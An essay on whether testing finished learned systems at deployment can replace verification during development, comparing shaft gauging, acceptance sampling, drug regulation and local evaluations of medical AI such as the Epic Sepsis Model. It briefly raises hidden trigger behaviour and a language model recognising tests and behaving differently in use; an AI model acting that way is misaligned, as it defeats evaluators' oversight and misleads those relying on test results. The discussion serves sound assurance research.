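# Whether Testing at Deployment Can Replace Verification During Development of Learned Systems

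## How machined parts and learned systems are checked

A learned system is a computer system whose behaviour comes from parameters that an algorithm has fitted to data, rather than from rules that somebody wrote, as in an ordinary program. Examples include image classifiers, speech recognisers and large language models. People who have to show that a learned system is safe can check the requirements, the data and the training while they build it, or test what it does once it is finished. Collecting either kind of evidence costs money, and a hospital or carmaker that buys a finished model may have no access to the evidence from development. So it matters in practice whether testing the finished system is enough to show that it is safe.

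Long before anyone trained a neural network, manufacturers had to decide whether testing finished parts could replace checks during production. Their answer shows how learned systems differ from machined parts.

### A shaft and its drawing

A design engineer's drawing of a steel shaft gives the diameter with a tolerance, the range allowed for the actual diameter, such as 24.98 mm to 25.00 mm.

An inspector compares the steel with the drawing using a pair of gauges. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Gauging Practice for Plain Workpieces* (1971) sets out the method. The GO gauge is a ring with the largest permitted diameter, and it must slide over the shaft. The NO GO gauge has two opposite contact points, spaced at the smallest permitted diameter, and it must not pass over the shaft at any position. The gauges have different shapes because they catch different errors. A slightly bent shaft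 can have the right diameter everywhere and still jam in its hole, so the GO ring has to enclose the shaft's full form. A ring cannot detect a single thin spot, so the NO GO gauge checks the diameter point by point.

A purchaser can repeat these checks. The same standard lets the purchaser's inspector use the factory's gauges, after checking their accuracy, or bring a separate set. Beyond the drawing, the inspector needs almost no information from the factory. However, because a full-length ring is awkward to handle, the standard permits a shorter one where the inspector knows or assumes that the manufacturing process keeps shafts straight enough. Measuring even a plain steel cylinder therefore sometimes depends on knowledge of how the factory made it.

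Gauging finds bad shafts after the factory has made them, so workers also monitor the process to catch problems sooner. The usual tool is the control chart, which Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories sketched in a memorandum of 16 May 1924, according to *How did Statistical Quality Control Begin?*, a page in the engineering handbook of NIST, the United States' standards institute. A worker might measure a few shafts every hour and plot their average diameter. The chart has a centre line at the process's usual average and a limit on either side, commonly three standard deviations away. If the measurements follow a normal distribution and nothing has changed, about 27 points in 10,000 fall outside the limits, according to NIST's *What are Control Charts?*. A point outside is therefore a good reason to look for a cause, such as a worn cutting tool. Lawson (2021), in *Shewhart Control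 Charts in Phase I*, points out that the control limits come from data on what the process can currently do, while the designer sets the tolerance. A point can therefore fall outside the control limits while every shaft is still within tolerance.

### A sampling plan in numbers

A purchaser of 10,000 shafts may not want to gauge them all, and testing every piece is not an option when the test destroys it. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* recounts that the American military sampled bullets for this reason in the Second World War. In acceptance sampling, the inspector draws a random sample from the delivery, called a lot, and accepts or rejects the whole lot based on the result. A simple plan has two numbers, the sample size *n* and the largest number of defective pieces *c* allowed in the sample.

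NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* uses a plan with *n* = 52 and *c* = 3. If a fraction *p* of a large lot is defective, the chance that the inspector accepts the lot is the chance of finding three or fewer defectives among the 52:

P(accept) = the sum, for d = 0 to c, of [n! / (d! (n − d)!)] × p^d × (1 − p)^(n − d)

If one shaft in ten in a lot is bad, the chance of finding no bad shaft in the sample is 0.004, of finding one 0.024, of finding two 0.068 and of finding three 0.127. These add up to 0.223, so the purchaser accepts such a lot more than one time in five. If 5% of the shafts are bad, the chance of acceptance is 0.739, and if 1% are bad, it is 0.998.

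Quality engineers call the chance of accepting an intolerably bad lot the consumer's risk, and the chance of rejecting an acceptable one the producer's risk. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* gives typical values from 0.2 down to 0.01 for either risk. A purchaser who considers 10% defective intolerable would find the 52-piece plan a little too weak, and would need to use a larger sample or allow fewer defectives in it.

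### Why quality engineers distrusted final inspection

The American statistician W. Edwards Deming told managers to stop relying on inspection, which is the third point listed in the Institute for Manufacturing's *Deming's 14 points*. The best-known wording of this idea, "You can not inspect quality into a product," comes from Harold Dodge, one of the inventors of acceptance sampling, whom Deming credited. Hunter's *Inspection is too late* quotes Deming as saying that a product already has quality or lacks it by the time the inspector arrives.

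NIST gives figures for the 52-piece plan when the factory gauges every piece in any lot of 10,000 that fails the sample and replaces the bad ones with good ones. If the process makes 10% bad shafts, about 2.2% of the shafts customers receive are bad, and inspectors gauge nearly 7,800 shafts per lot on average. If the process makes 1% bad shafts, customers receive just under 1% bad, and inspectors gauge about 70 per lot. The better process therefore delivers fewer bad shafts with roughly a hundredth of the gauging.

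Manufacturers nevertheless kept final inspection. Baudin (2012) observes that even the best car manufacturers test every engine before it moves on to assembly, and that Deming himself allowed exceptions. Hunter adds that inspection results are useful as data about the process.

Deming and Dodge were talking about what makes a product good, whereas a purchaser wants evidence that it is good. Gauging a shaft does not make it rounder, but somebody who has carefully gauged every shaft in a crate has excellent evidence that they fit, however the factory made them. So the slogan alone does not settle whether tests of a finished model are enough. That depends on whether anyone can gauge a model the way an inspector gauges a shaft.

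### A classifier on its way to a hospital

Suppose a hospital wants software to check chest X-rays as they arrive and flag any that may show a collapsed lung, so that a radiologist reads those first. A company in another country offers a classifier, a neural network that takes an image and returns a score between 0 and 1. This example is invented, but the steps from idea to clinical use follow those that *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) describes for safety-critical models in general.

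The company and its medical advisers first set requirements. They decide that the classifier should catch at least 95 of every 100 collapsed lungs and flag no more than 10 of every 100 clear images. They also have to decide where those figures are meant to hold, including whether they cover children as well as adults, and images from portable bedside machines. *Towards a Common Testing Terminology for Software Engineering and Data Science Experts* (Jöckel, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) calls this the target application scope. Doctors can check all of this on paper, before any model exists, by looking for patients the requirements omit.

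Then the company collects images, and radiologists label each one "collapsed" or "clear". Engineers convert the files to a common format and may add slightly rotated or brightened copies where real examples are scarce. They set some images aside for later testing and use the rest for training. Reviewers can check a lot at this stage. A second radiologist can relabel a sample to see how often the two disagree. Reviewers can also count the portable-machine images and search for patients who appear in both the training and the test set, since a model can do well on those patients because it was trained on their images.

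Training fits the network's weights, the millions of numbers that determine how it turns an image into a score. Engineers choose a loss function, a formula that measures how wrong the scores are, and an algorithm changes the weights a little at a time to reduce the loss. Throughout training, they test the network on images held back from the training set and adjust settings such as the size of each change. If they save intermediate versions and records of the settings, a reviewer can later see how the model developed and when a weakness appeared.

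Few developers train a network from scratch. The company may take a network that another firm trained on everyday photographs and continue training it on X-rays, which engineers call fine-tuning. Ashmore and colleagues treat the wider practice, called transfer learning, as part of the same stage. The company may then be unable to find out what went into the original network, but it can run the same test images through the network before and after fine-tuning to see what got better and what got worse.

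When the training results look good enough, the company runs the model on the images it had set aside. If the model fails, the team goes back to train it further or gather more data. If it passes, engineers connect it to conventional software that fetches each X-ray from the hospital's archive, resizes it, feeds it to the network and puts a flag on the radiologist's list. They can check whether the images arrive the right way up and with the same brightness scale as in training, and whether a crash sets off an alarm or leaves the image unflagged, as if the model had found nothing.

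Installation comes last. At this point the hospital can run the classifier on its own patients' images, perhaps for some weeks without showing radiologists the flags, and compare its output with their findings. Ashmore and colleagues also count monitoring and updating during use as part of deployment, so checking continues after installation.

### Where the comparison with the shaft breaks down

An inspector who measures a shaft at 24.95 mm can tell from the drawing that it is wrong, and by how much. An engineer who finds a weight of 0.0371 in the classifier's file has no specified value to compare it with, and a second training run on the same images could produce quite different weights and an equally good classifier. The hospital can use a checksum, a short code computed from a file, to confirm that it received exactly the file the company released, but this doesn't show whether the classifier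 in that file is any good.

The lack of a drawing also changes what happens after a failed test. In ordinary software, engineers trace a failure to a fault in the code and fix it. According to Jöckel and colleagues, trained models contain no equivalent fault. A developer whose model misses its target has to build a new one and test it on fresh data, because knowledge of the old test data could influence the new model and inflate its results.

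Shafts differ from one another because tools wear and steel varies. Copies of the classifier do not. Fifty-two copies hold the same weights, and on equivalent hardware and software they return the same score for the same image. This makes the 52-piece plan useless if the pieces are copies: a hospital chain that has tested one copy learns nothing about the weights from testing 51 more. If the classifier misses small collapses in images from portable machines, it misses them in every hospital that runs it. A fault of this kind is a design fault, like a wrong number on the drawing of the shaft. (Ordinary software has the same trait, though there the engineers can at least read the design.)

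The hospital can still test the classifier on a sample of inputs. Each test image corresponds to a shaft, a wrong answer counts as a defect, and the lot is all the images the classifier will process in use. The binomial formula still applies if the test images are drawn at random from that lot. This is easy to arrange with shafts because the whole lot is in the crate, but most of the images the classifier will process do not exist yet.

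The requirement for the shaft fits on one line, but nobody can write down, in terms of pixels, the rule that separates a collapsed lung from a fold of skin, which is why the company used machine learning. Jöckel and colleagues argue that a learned component cannot have a specification in the software engineer's full sense, a document that states required behaviour completely and precisely enough to check a system against it. It has a collection of examples and a target, such as accuracy of at least 95%, perhaps with 99.9% confidence required that the true figure is no lower. Ashmore and colleagues go further and say that the data encode the requirements. If so, a wrong label is an error in the specification. If the same radiologists labelled the training images and the test images, a model that has learned their mistakes will be marked correct for repeating them.

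### Names for the checks

Verification checks whether a system meets its stated requirements, and validation checks whether it serves its intended users. The classifier could pass verification by catching 96% of collapsed lungs but fail validation because the hospital's radiologists already spot them within minutes. Machine-learning engineers use "validation" to mean the repeated testing they do during training to adjust their settings. Ashmore and colleagues warn that this differs fundamentally from the software engineer's sense, which is an independent assessment of whether the system meets its users' needs. The software engineer's sense is the one that matters for safety.

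In release testing, the developer tests the finished model before anyone else receives it. Acceptance testing takes place where the system will be used, and the installer, or someone acting for the installer, decides whether to put it into service. Both are deployment-time testing because they examine the finished system without using evidence of how it was built. Development-stage verification covers checks on requirements, data, training and intermediate models, as well as mathematical analysis of the trained network.

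The textbook chapter *Quality Assurance Basics* distinguishes three ways of checking software. Dynamic approaches run it, static approaches analyse it without running it, and process evaluation looks at how people produced it. Running the classifier on a thousand X-rays is a dynamic test, and proving mathematically that no small change in brightness can alter its score by more than a given amount would be static analysis. Both approaches yield product evidence. Reading the company's labelling instructions is process evaluation, which yields process evidence.

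Both dynamic testing and static analysis can be done during development or at deployment. Engineers run dynamic tests throughout training, and a buyer who holds the weights could in principle analyse them statically on the day of installation. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Verification of the learned model* accepts either method but requires that the test data share nothing with the data used for learning. A hospital that tests on its own archive can meet that requirement only if it knows something about the development process, namely that the company never trained on those images.

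Deployment-time testing *substitutes* for development-stage verification when it supports a given safety property, with the confidence the use demands, without any evidence from development. Whether it does can differ from one property to the next. An afternoon of timing the classifier may be enough to show that it returns its score in time, but would not show how it handles a kind of injury that appears in none of the hospital's test images.

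## The argument that testing at deployment is enough

A hospital that tests the finished X-ray classifier examines the system that will affect its patients, whereas reviewers who study the training images can only make a weak inference about what the network will do. According to *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, learning algorithms are so sensitive to tiny changes in the training data, even to the order of the examples, that nobody can in practice predict the final model from the data. However good the company's records are, people still have to run the model to find out what it does.

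Some work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, goes further and relies on the final tests for nearly the whole argument. Developers of these models have begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain that the published proposals treat a model as safe to release because its developer finds nothing wrong when testing it at deployment. They argue that no other safety-critical industry would accept this. Aircraft engines, they say, are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not because test planes don't crash. This may describe aviation fairly, but like Dodge's slogan about inspection, it concerns what makes a product good. Tests could still be enough for an outsider who only wants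 evidence, depending on what "enough" means.

### Substitution, stated exactly

Take one safety property, such as catching at least 95% of collapsed lungs at a particular hospital, and a test plan that ends in acceptance or rejection. Let α be the largest chance of accepting a bad system that the installer will tolerate. The test substitutes for development-stage verification of that property, at confidence 1 − α, if two conditions hold. The first is that

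P(accept | the system lacks the property) ≤ α

for any system the installer might receive. The second is that the installer can justify this inequality without evidence of how the developer built the system.

Here α is the consumer's risk from acceptance sampling, applied to a model instead of a crate of shafts. A plan that rejects everything would satisfy the inequality, so a useful plan must also accept good systems most of the time. The shortened GO ring fails this second condition, because inspectors can rely on that ring only if they know something about the factory's process.

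Installers should settle α and the pass mark before they see any results. European law points the same way: as *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) paraphrases the EU's AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must test before deployment in any event, against metrics they defined beforehand. (The same passage also mentions testing throughout development, so the Act is no precedent for dropping the earlier stage.)

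Even when a test has 95% confidence, the chance that an accepted system is good depends on how common bad systems are. Suppose bad classifiers pass the test 5% of the time and good ones always pass. If one in ten classifiers on the market is bad, about 0.6% of the accepted ones are bad (0.005 out of 0.905). If nine in ten are bad, the figure is 31% (0.045 out of 0.145). To judge how likely its accepted classifier is to be good, a hospital therefore needs some idea of how common bad ones are on the market, and knowing how companies develop their models is one way to get it. The definition above considers only how often the test catches bad systems, which makes it somewhat easier for testing to count as a substitute for verification.

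### Six kinds of property

People want several things when they ask for a safe model, and a test that settles whether a model meets one of these requirements can be useless for another. Most of the requirements fall into six kinds.

- Average accuracy at a site. The classifier catches 95 of every 100 collapsed lungs among this hospital's patients.
- The rate of rare dangerous failures. The classifier misses an immediately life-threatening collapse in fewer than, say, one in 100,000 images. The average can look excellent while this rate is far too high.
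- A property that must hold for every input in a region. For a stated set of images, no change in brightness of up to 2% turns "collapsed" into "clear". A single exception makes the claim false, even if no patient's image ever hits it.
- Absence of hidden conditional behaviour. No special input, such as a small mark in the corner of an image, makes the classifier behave in a way it shows on no ordinary image.
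- Facts of origin, such as which data the company used and whether it had permission to use them.
- Safety of the development work itself. Nobody came to harm while the company built and tried out the model. This matters more for a language model that can run programs and reach other computers during training than for an image classifier on a closed network.

### Six premises

The argument for replacing verification during development with testing at deployment succeeds for a given property if six premises hold for that property, even if they don't hold for learned systems in general.

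1. Test conditions match use. The patients, the machines and the software around the model are the ones it will meet later. Even the form of the questions can matter for a language model: *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports differences of about 5 to 20 percentage points in measured safety between test formats.
2. There are enough trials. An average needs a few hundred, and a rare failure may need more than anybody can run.
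3. The system behaves in use as it does under test. A shaft cannot tell a gauge from a bearing, but a language model may be able to recognise a test.
4. No serious harm comes before the test, and people can still act on a failure they find then. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) recommends that American defence and intelligence agencies begin operational testing only with models that already appear reliable and governable in developmental testing, which keeps the worst candidates out of operational trials.
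5. The system accepted stays the system in use. Updates can break this premise, and so can neglect. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) therefore asks for evidence that controls and monitoring remain effective over time, on top of evidence of safe behaviour under test.
6. Every required property shows in behaviour. *“Just” accuracy?* denies this for software that allocates medical resources, on the ground that a fair procedure requires an explanation, however accurate the allocations are.

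If all six premises hold, development evidence seems to add nothing. The property shows in behaviour, the behaviour under test is a fair sample of the behaviour in use, and the sample is large enough to measure the property. The measurement stays valid because nobody changes the system, and it is made early enough to prevent harm. So anyone who also asks for training records should be able to name the premise that fails for the property they care about.

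The installer has more control over some premises than others. A hospital can make its test conditions realistic, pay for more trials, and compare checksums to check that nobody has swapped the file. It is harder to establish that the model would behave the same way outside the test, because repeating the same test is not enough. If the hospital believes this only because it knows and trusts the engineers who trained the model, it is relying on process evidence, and the second condition in the definition is not met.

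### Medicines that nobody can explain

The best defence of the argument comes from medicine, where doctors rely on trial results for products whose workings nobody understands. The philosopher Alex John London compared these products with black-box AI, whose outputs people can observe but whose reasoning they cannot follow. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* recounts his point that physicians prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and that lithium has been used as a mood stabiliser for decades although researchers still cannot explain why it works. The paper itself argues that physicians should avoid straightforward uses of black-box AI, and it treats London's point as the best objection to that view.

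London also points out that medical theories often turn out to be wrong, which is a problem for anyone who trusts in good design. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that this theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. They stopped the trial early because people who took the supplements had more cancer and more deaths than those who did not. A reviewer who judged either treatment by the reasoning behind it might well have approved it.

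These two cases show that good reasons during development cannot replace a trial. They don't show that a trial can replace good reasons during development, which the argument for substitution needs. The important evidence for that claim is that regulators approve drugs on trial results even when the mechanism is unknown. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Refusal to approve an NDA* lists the grounds on which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, may turn down a new drug application. The list includes inadequate safety tests and a lack of well-controlled studies showing that the drug works, but not ignorance of the mechanism. If the mechanism of action is unknown, the labelling rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017) require the label to say so.

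Someone who thinks testing at deployment can replace verification can treat the classifier like lithium. Nobody can read the network's weights, just as nobody can explain how lithium works, but the hospital can count how many collapsed lungs the network catches. As in a drug trial, the patients in the test must resemble the eventual patients, there must be enough of them, and the product used later must be the one that was tested. A drug trial can also assume that the drug cannot recognise that it is being tested, which may not be true of a learned system.

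Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus on whether clinical AI must be explainable. One objection they quote to the comparison with drugs is that doctors can usually apply the results of a drug trial to ordinary care, while a model that did well in one hospital may do badly in another in the same city. *Stop comparing spells*, a reply to the pragmatic case for black boxes, adds that such a failure can go unnoticed until it has harmed somebody. This challenges the first premise, but a hospital can answer at least part of the objection by testing the model on its own patients instead of relying on a trial elsewhere.

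Blackman and Veerapen argue that poor performance in a new place reflects the quality of the algorithm and its training data, and that transparent development practices can reveal it without any explanation of individual outputs. A doctor could compare a patient with the people in the training data, much as doctors check whether a drug trial included patients of the right age. This is a good answer to the demand for explanations, but it doesn't support doing without development evidence, because it relies on transparency about development.

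London's own position has the same limit. He disagrees with people who would reject an accurate model because nobody can explain it. But he also wants developers to test a model's robustness on several data sets during development, and he wants trials before clinical use and audits afterwards. His argument supports judging a model by measured outcomes, but it offers much less guidance on whether the hospital can ignore where the model came from.

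### What manufacturing controls add to the comparison

Critics of the analogy can point out that drug regulators consider manufacturing as well as trial results. Grounds for refusing a drug include inadequate manufacturing methods and a refusal to let officials inspect the facilities. FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* states that "testing alone is not adequate to ensure quality". It explains that a manufacturer may test only 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million, because testing destroys the tablets and patients need the rest. The agency can ask a court to let it seize drugs from a badly run factory even without direct evidence of a defect, although it acknowledges that those drugs may still meet their specifications.

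This apparent refusal of substitution rests on the need for consistent manufacturing. The trial showed what a certain substance does to patients, and the factory controls make sure that next year's tablets contain the same substance. Software needs almost no such controls, since copies of the classifier are identical and testing does not use them up. The FDA's argument about 100 tablets therefore does not apply to copies of a fixed model, and it gives no reason to inspect how the company trained the original.

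Biological medicines, such as vaccines and antibodies, are a closer comparison. They generally come from living material and are usually too complex for chemists to characterise fully. FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions About Therapeutic Biological Products* says that their manufacturing processes often define them. A change in the process can alter the molecule in a way that standard laboratory tests miss and that profoundly affects its safety. Similarly, retraining a network may change its behaviour in ways that a short routine test would not detect. The fifth premise then fails, and the old trial no longer covers the new product.

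The FDA responds to such a change mostly with more testing. The manufacturer may have to run new clinical studies, or may avoid them if laboratory and functional tests show that the old and new products are comparable. Either way, the deciding evidence comes from the product, and the agency uses its knowledge of the process to judge when it needs fresh evidence. But the agency also follows production of these medicines from the early stages, and it licenses the process and the facilities as well as the product. So where chemists cannot fully characterise a product, the regulator relies on evidence about both the product and the process. This is a precedent against replacing verification during development with testing at deployment when models keep changing, but a much weaker one when a model stays fixed.

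Other grounds for refusal concern how tests were run and reported, rather than how tablets are made. The FDA may refuse a drug because an essential laboratory study broke the rules of good laboratory practice, or because the applicant left out an investigation without explaining why. A hospital that runs its own acceptance test knows how that test was run and reported, but one that relies on the developer's release testing has to find out.

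The agency may also refuse a drug if a clinical trial did not adequately protect its participants. Nobody could discover that failure by studying the finished drug, which may work well. Human trials begin only after laboratory and animal tests have indicated that the trials are reasonably safe. Drug regulators require this earlier evidence because the decisive test can itself hurt people, so they don't take the fourth premise for granted.

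### A yes and a no for the same classifier

Suppose the hospital wants to know whether the classifier catches more than 95% of collapsed lungs among its own adult patients, and will accept a 5% risk of being wrong. It records the checksum of the delivered file. Then it runs the classifier only on new images, without showing anyone the flags, until radiologists have confirmed 400 collapsed lungs. These images did not exist when the company delivered the file, so the company cannot have trained on them, and the hospital does not need to ask about the training set.

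The plan accepts the classifier if it misses 12 or fewer of the 400. By the binomial formula, a classifier that catches 95% or less has less than a one in twenty chance of passing, while one that catches 98% has more than a nine in ten chance. The premises look sound for this property. The patients are the hospital's own, the radiologists work as usual during the trial, and the network gets the same image whether or not anyone will act on its answer. The trial doesn't count collapses that the radiologists overlook, which is a weakness, but the company's training records would not fix it. If the hospital keeps the same file and its patients and machines do not change much, testing at deployment can replace verification during development for this average.

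The hospital may also want to be sure that the company had permission to use every image in its training set. Imagine two companies that run the same training program, with the same settings, on the same images, and end up with identical files. One company had permission and the other did not. Any test of the file gives the same results for both, so

P(accept | no permission) = P(accept | permission).

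A testing plan that accepts the second company's file at most 5% of the time will also accept the first company's file at most 5% of the time, and testing on another million X-rays would not change that. The hospital has to see the company's permissions and its record of the training images, or rely on someone who has checked them.

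## What testing at the place of use reveals

The X-ray company's records can show whether it had permission to use its training images, but they are weak evidence of how well the classifier will work at a particular hospital. The most direct way to satisfy the first premise, that test conditions match use, is to test the model where people will use it.

### Why a good model can do badly after installation

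A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs developers used to train or test a model and the inputs it receives in use. Scanners can cause one because manufacturers turn raw X-ray data into images in different ways. Suppose a network gives each mammogram (a breast X-ray) a risk score, and a clinic recalls every woman whose score is above a threshold. The same breast may score higher on one manufacturer's machine than on another's. If scores rise and the threshold stays the same, the clinic recalls more healthy women.

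*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a British regional programme in which the vendor's preset threshold gave a recall rate of 48.3%. Local calibration brought it down to 13.0%. The rate roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the mammography equipment, so the programme needed a separate threshold for each software version.

The mix of patients can shift too. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, mention models that predict which intensive-care patients with COVID-19 will die. These models are highly sensitive to each hospital's rules for admitting patients to intensive care, which vary with demand and capacity. A developer cannot settle these rules in advance, because the hospital makes them and may change them while the model is in use.

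An integration fault lies in the connection between the network and the software around it. A systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools for the detection and measurement of brain haemorrhages cites a study in which 5.5% of the cases with bleeding failed to process. A scan that fails to process produces no alert, and unless the software reports the failure, the radiologist sees what she would see for a healthy brain. Engineers who test only the network, on scans they have already prepared, will miss this fault because they skip the step that fails. Hawkins and colleagues therefore make integration testing a separate activity, after verification of the model itself.

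Staff can also affect what a tool achieves without changing the network or its inputs. Suppose a hospital's software warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Tired of false alarms, the staff set it to mute a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one. If a false alarm sounds at eight in the morning, nobody sees a correct alert at two in the afternoon, even though the network calculated the right score.

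### Models that score the same and behave differently

A developer who tests carefully may still be unable to tell which of two models will work well at a new hospital. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

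A made-up model with two inputs shows how this happens. Suppose its score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ measures a real sign of a collapsed lung and x₂ measures a pattern that one brand of scanner adds around that sign. If x₁ and x₂ are equal in every image the company has, all pairs of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 give the same scores on those images, so no test on images from that source can tell the pairs apart. If the scanner at a hospital that installs the model changes x₂ by δ, the score changes by w₂δ, which is 0 if w₂ = 0 and δ if w₂ = 1. Which pair the hospital receives may depend on the random numbers used to start training.

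D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar problem, in which a model scores best by relying on the wrong feature of its training data. Their example is a skin-cancer network that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious patches. Because the ink showed which patches had worried the doctors, the best-scoring model had to use it, and a second training run would probably fail in the same way. With underspecification, two runs of the same procedure can fail differently, or one can fail while the other works.

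The researchers tested ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The versions differed only in their random starting point for fine-tuning, and none had been trained on images from one of the camera types used in the test. Accuracy varied more between versions on this new camera type than on the standard test set. The new-camera set was small, with 287 images against 3,712, but a statistical test suggested that its size did not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). The researchers also compared two versions' predicted risks with how often patients had the disease. The two versions' results were similar on the four familiar camera types but differed markedly on the fifth.

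They found something similar with hospital records from 703,782 patients. Fifteen models, built from three network designs with five random starts each, predicted acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. All fifteen scored between 34.59 and 36.61 out of 100 on a measure of accuracy. The researchers then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, to see how far the models relied on hospital routine. Scores fell and varied more between models. In two models that differed only in their random start, these changes reversed many decisions about who was at risk, mostly at different points in the records for each model.

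A hospital can't tell from a good held-out score which of several equally high-scoring models it has bought. D'Amour and colleagues add that a stress test's result applies to the one trained model tested, not to the method that produced it.

These experiments were themselves development-stage tests, and any company can and should hold back images from one type of camera and try its model on them. But such tests cover only differences that somebody has thought of and has data for. The hospital doesn't need to guess how its images differ from the company's, because its own archive already contains them.

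### A sepsis model before and after 2021

The best-known local test to contradict a developer's figures involved a sepsis prediction model. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model updated each patient's risk score every 15 minutes.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on the records of 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's area under the curve, or AUC, was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than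 guessing. With alerts set at a score of 6 or more, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which sepsis occurred, or 67%. It still raised alerts in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, and only about one in eight of those involved sepsis. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the Michigan team conceded that Epic's analysis was not wrong. The two sides had defined sepsis differently, and Epic had used billing codes, which the team considered too imprecise to be meaningful to patients. At least part of the gap between their results therefore came from how the requirement defined sepsis, not from anything peculiar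 to Michigan. A local test can expose this kind of mistake because local doctors decide what counts as a correct answer. Reviewers could also have found it earlier by reading Epic's definition.

The 2021 figures describe a model that Epic has since replaced. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists possible reasons for the old model's poor results, including its use of antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert that depends on the order may come too late to help. The second version, released in 2022, uses a different statistical method and lets each hospital fine-tune the model on its own past patients.

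The researchers evaluated this version on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version, which ran in the background on the same patients. In Epic's own tests at three sites, the second version's AUC had been 0.83 to 0.86. In this case, those tests predicted fairly well how the model would rank patients elsewhere.

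It didn't tell hospitals where to set the alarm. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare, in Atlanta, at 37. Blood tests caused another local difference. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient's blood count has not come back, because those scores vary too much. At Emory 9.8% of sepsis patients met the criteria before they had a usable score, and at Michigan 30.1% did. How quickly a hospital draws and analyses blood is not something that Epic can find in its training data. (As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations still had the first.)

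*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Boston, shows how much a test's result can depend on what the testers count. The researchers ran the second version, without fine-tuning, at three hospitals and hid its scores from staff. Of 31,951 stays, 1,049 involved sepsis. When the researchers judged each patient by the highest score, as many studies do, the AUC was 0.86. But doctors and nurses respond to alerts as they arrive. When the researchers judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. When they simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC dropped to 0.53. They think early false alarms silenced the alerts closest to the onset of sepsis.

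These results come from one hospital network, and the size of the drop may differ elsewhere. Wong, Currey and colleagues also judged individual predictions over a twelve-hour window, and their fine-tuned versions had an AUC between 0.75 and 0.85. Still, a hospital that plans to mute alerts has good reason to test the model with muting on.

### Recent local tests in radiology

Radiology departments have produced many similar comparisons. Most report sensitivity, the share of real cases a tool catches, and specificity, the share of healthy cases it correctly leaves alone. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found that the sensitivity of commercial tools was on average 0.077 lower in clinical use than in validation studies. For epidural bleeds, which lie just inside the skull, it was 0.134 lower.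 In *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, a 2026 study of 2,153 emergency scans, the software caught 84.0% of bleeds and trainee radiologists 96.4%.

Results for fracture detection vary widely. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* (2026) reports 74.5% sensitivity and 93.3% specificity for a tool that processed more than 23,000 chest X-ray studies without clinicians seeing its output. *Evaluating artificial intelligence in the diagnosis of hip fractures* (2026) reports 97.4% sensitivity for a hip fracture tool.

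Averages of such studies are easy to misread. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* (2026) reports a sensitivity of 0.77 for commercial tools and 0.88 for non-commercial ones. But every study of a commercial tool used data from outside the developer's own collection, while some studies of non-commercial tools did not. The commercial tools may have scored lower because their tests were harder.

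The largest failure occurred in patients outside a tool's approved age range. *Developing an artificial intelligence tool for detecting fractures of child abuse* (2026) tested BoneView, a commercial fracture detector, on X-rays of 16 infants with a median age of 2.4 months. BoneView found 46.1% of the fractures and interpreted only 306 of the 367 images. *Multivendor comparison study of artificial intelligence software for automated fracture detection* (2025) lists it as approved for patients over two years old. A hospital could therefore learn from the approval alone that it shouldn't rely on the tool for infants, but the test showed how poorly the tool performs on them, which results from older children could not have shown.

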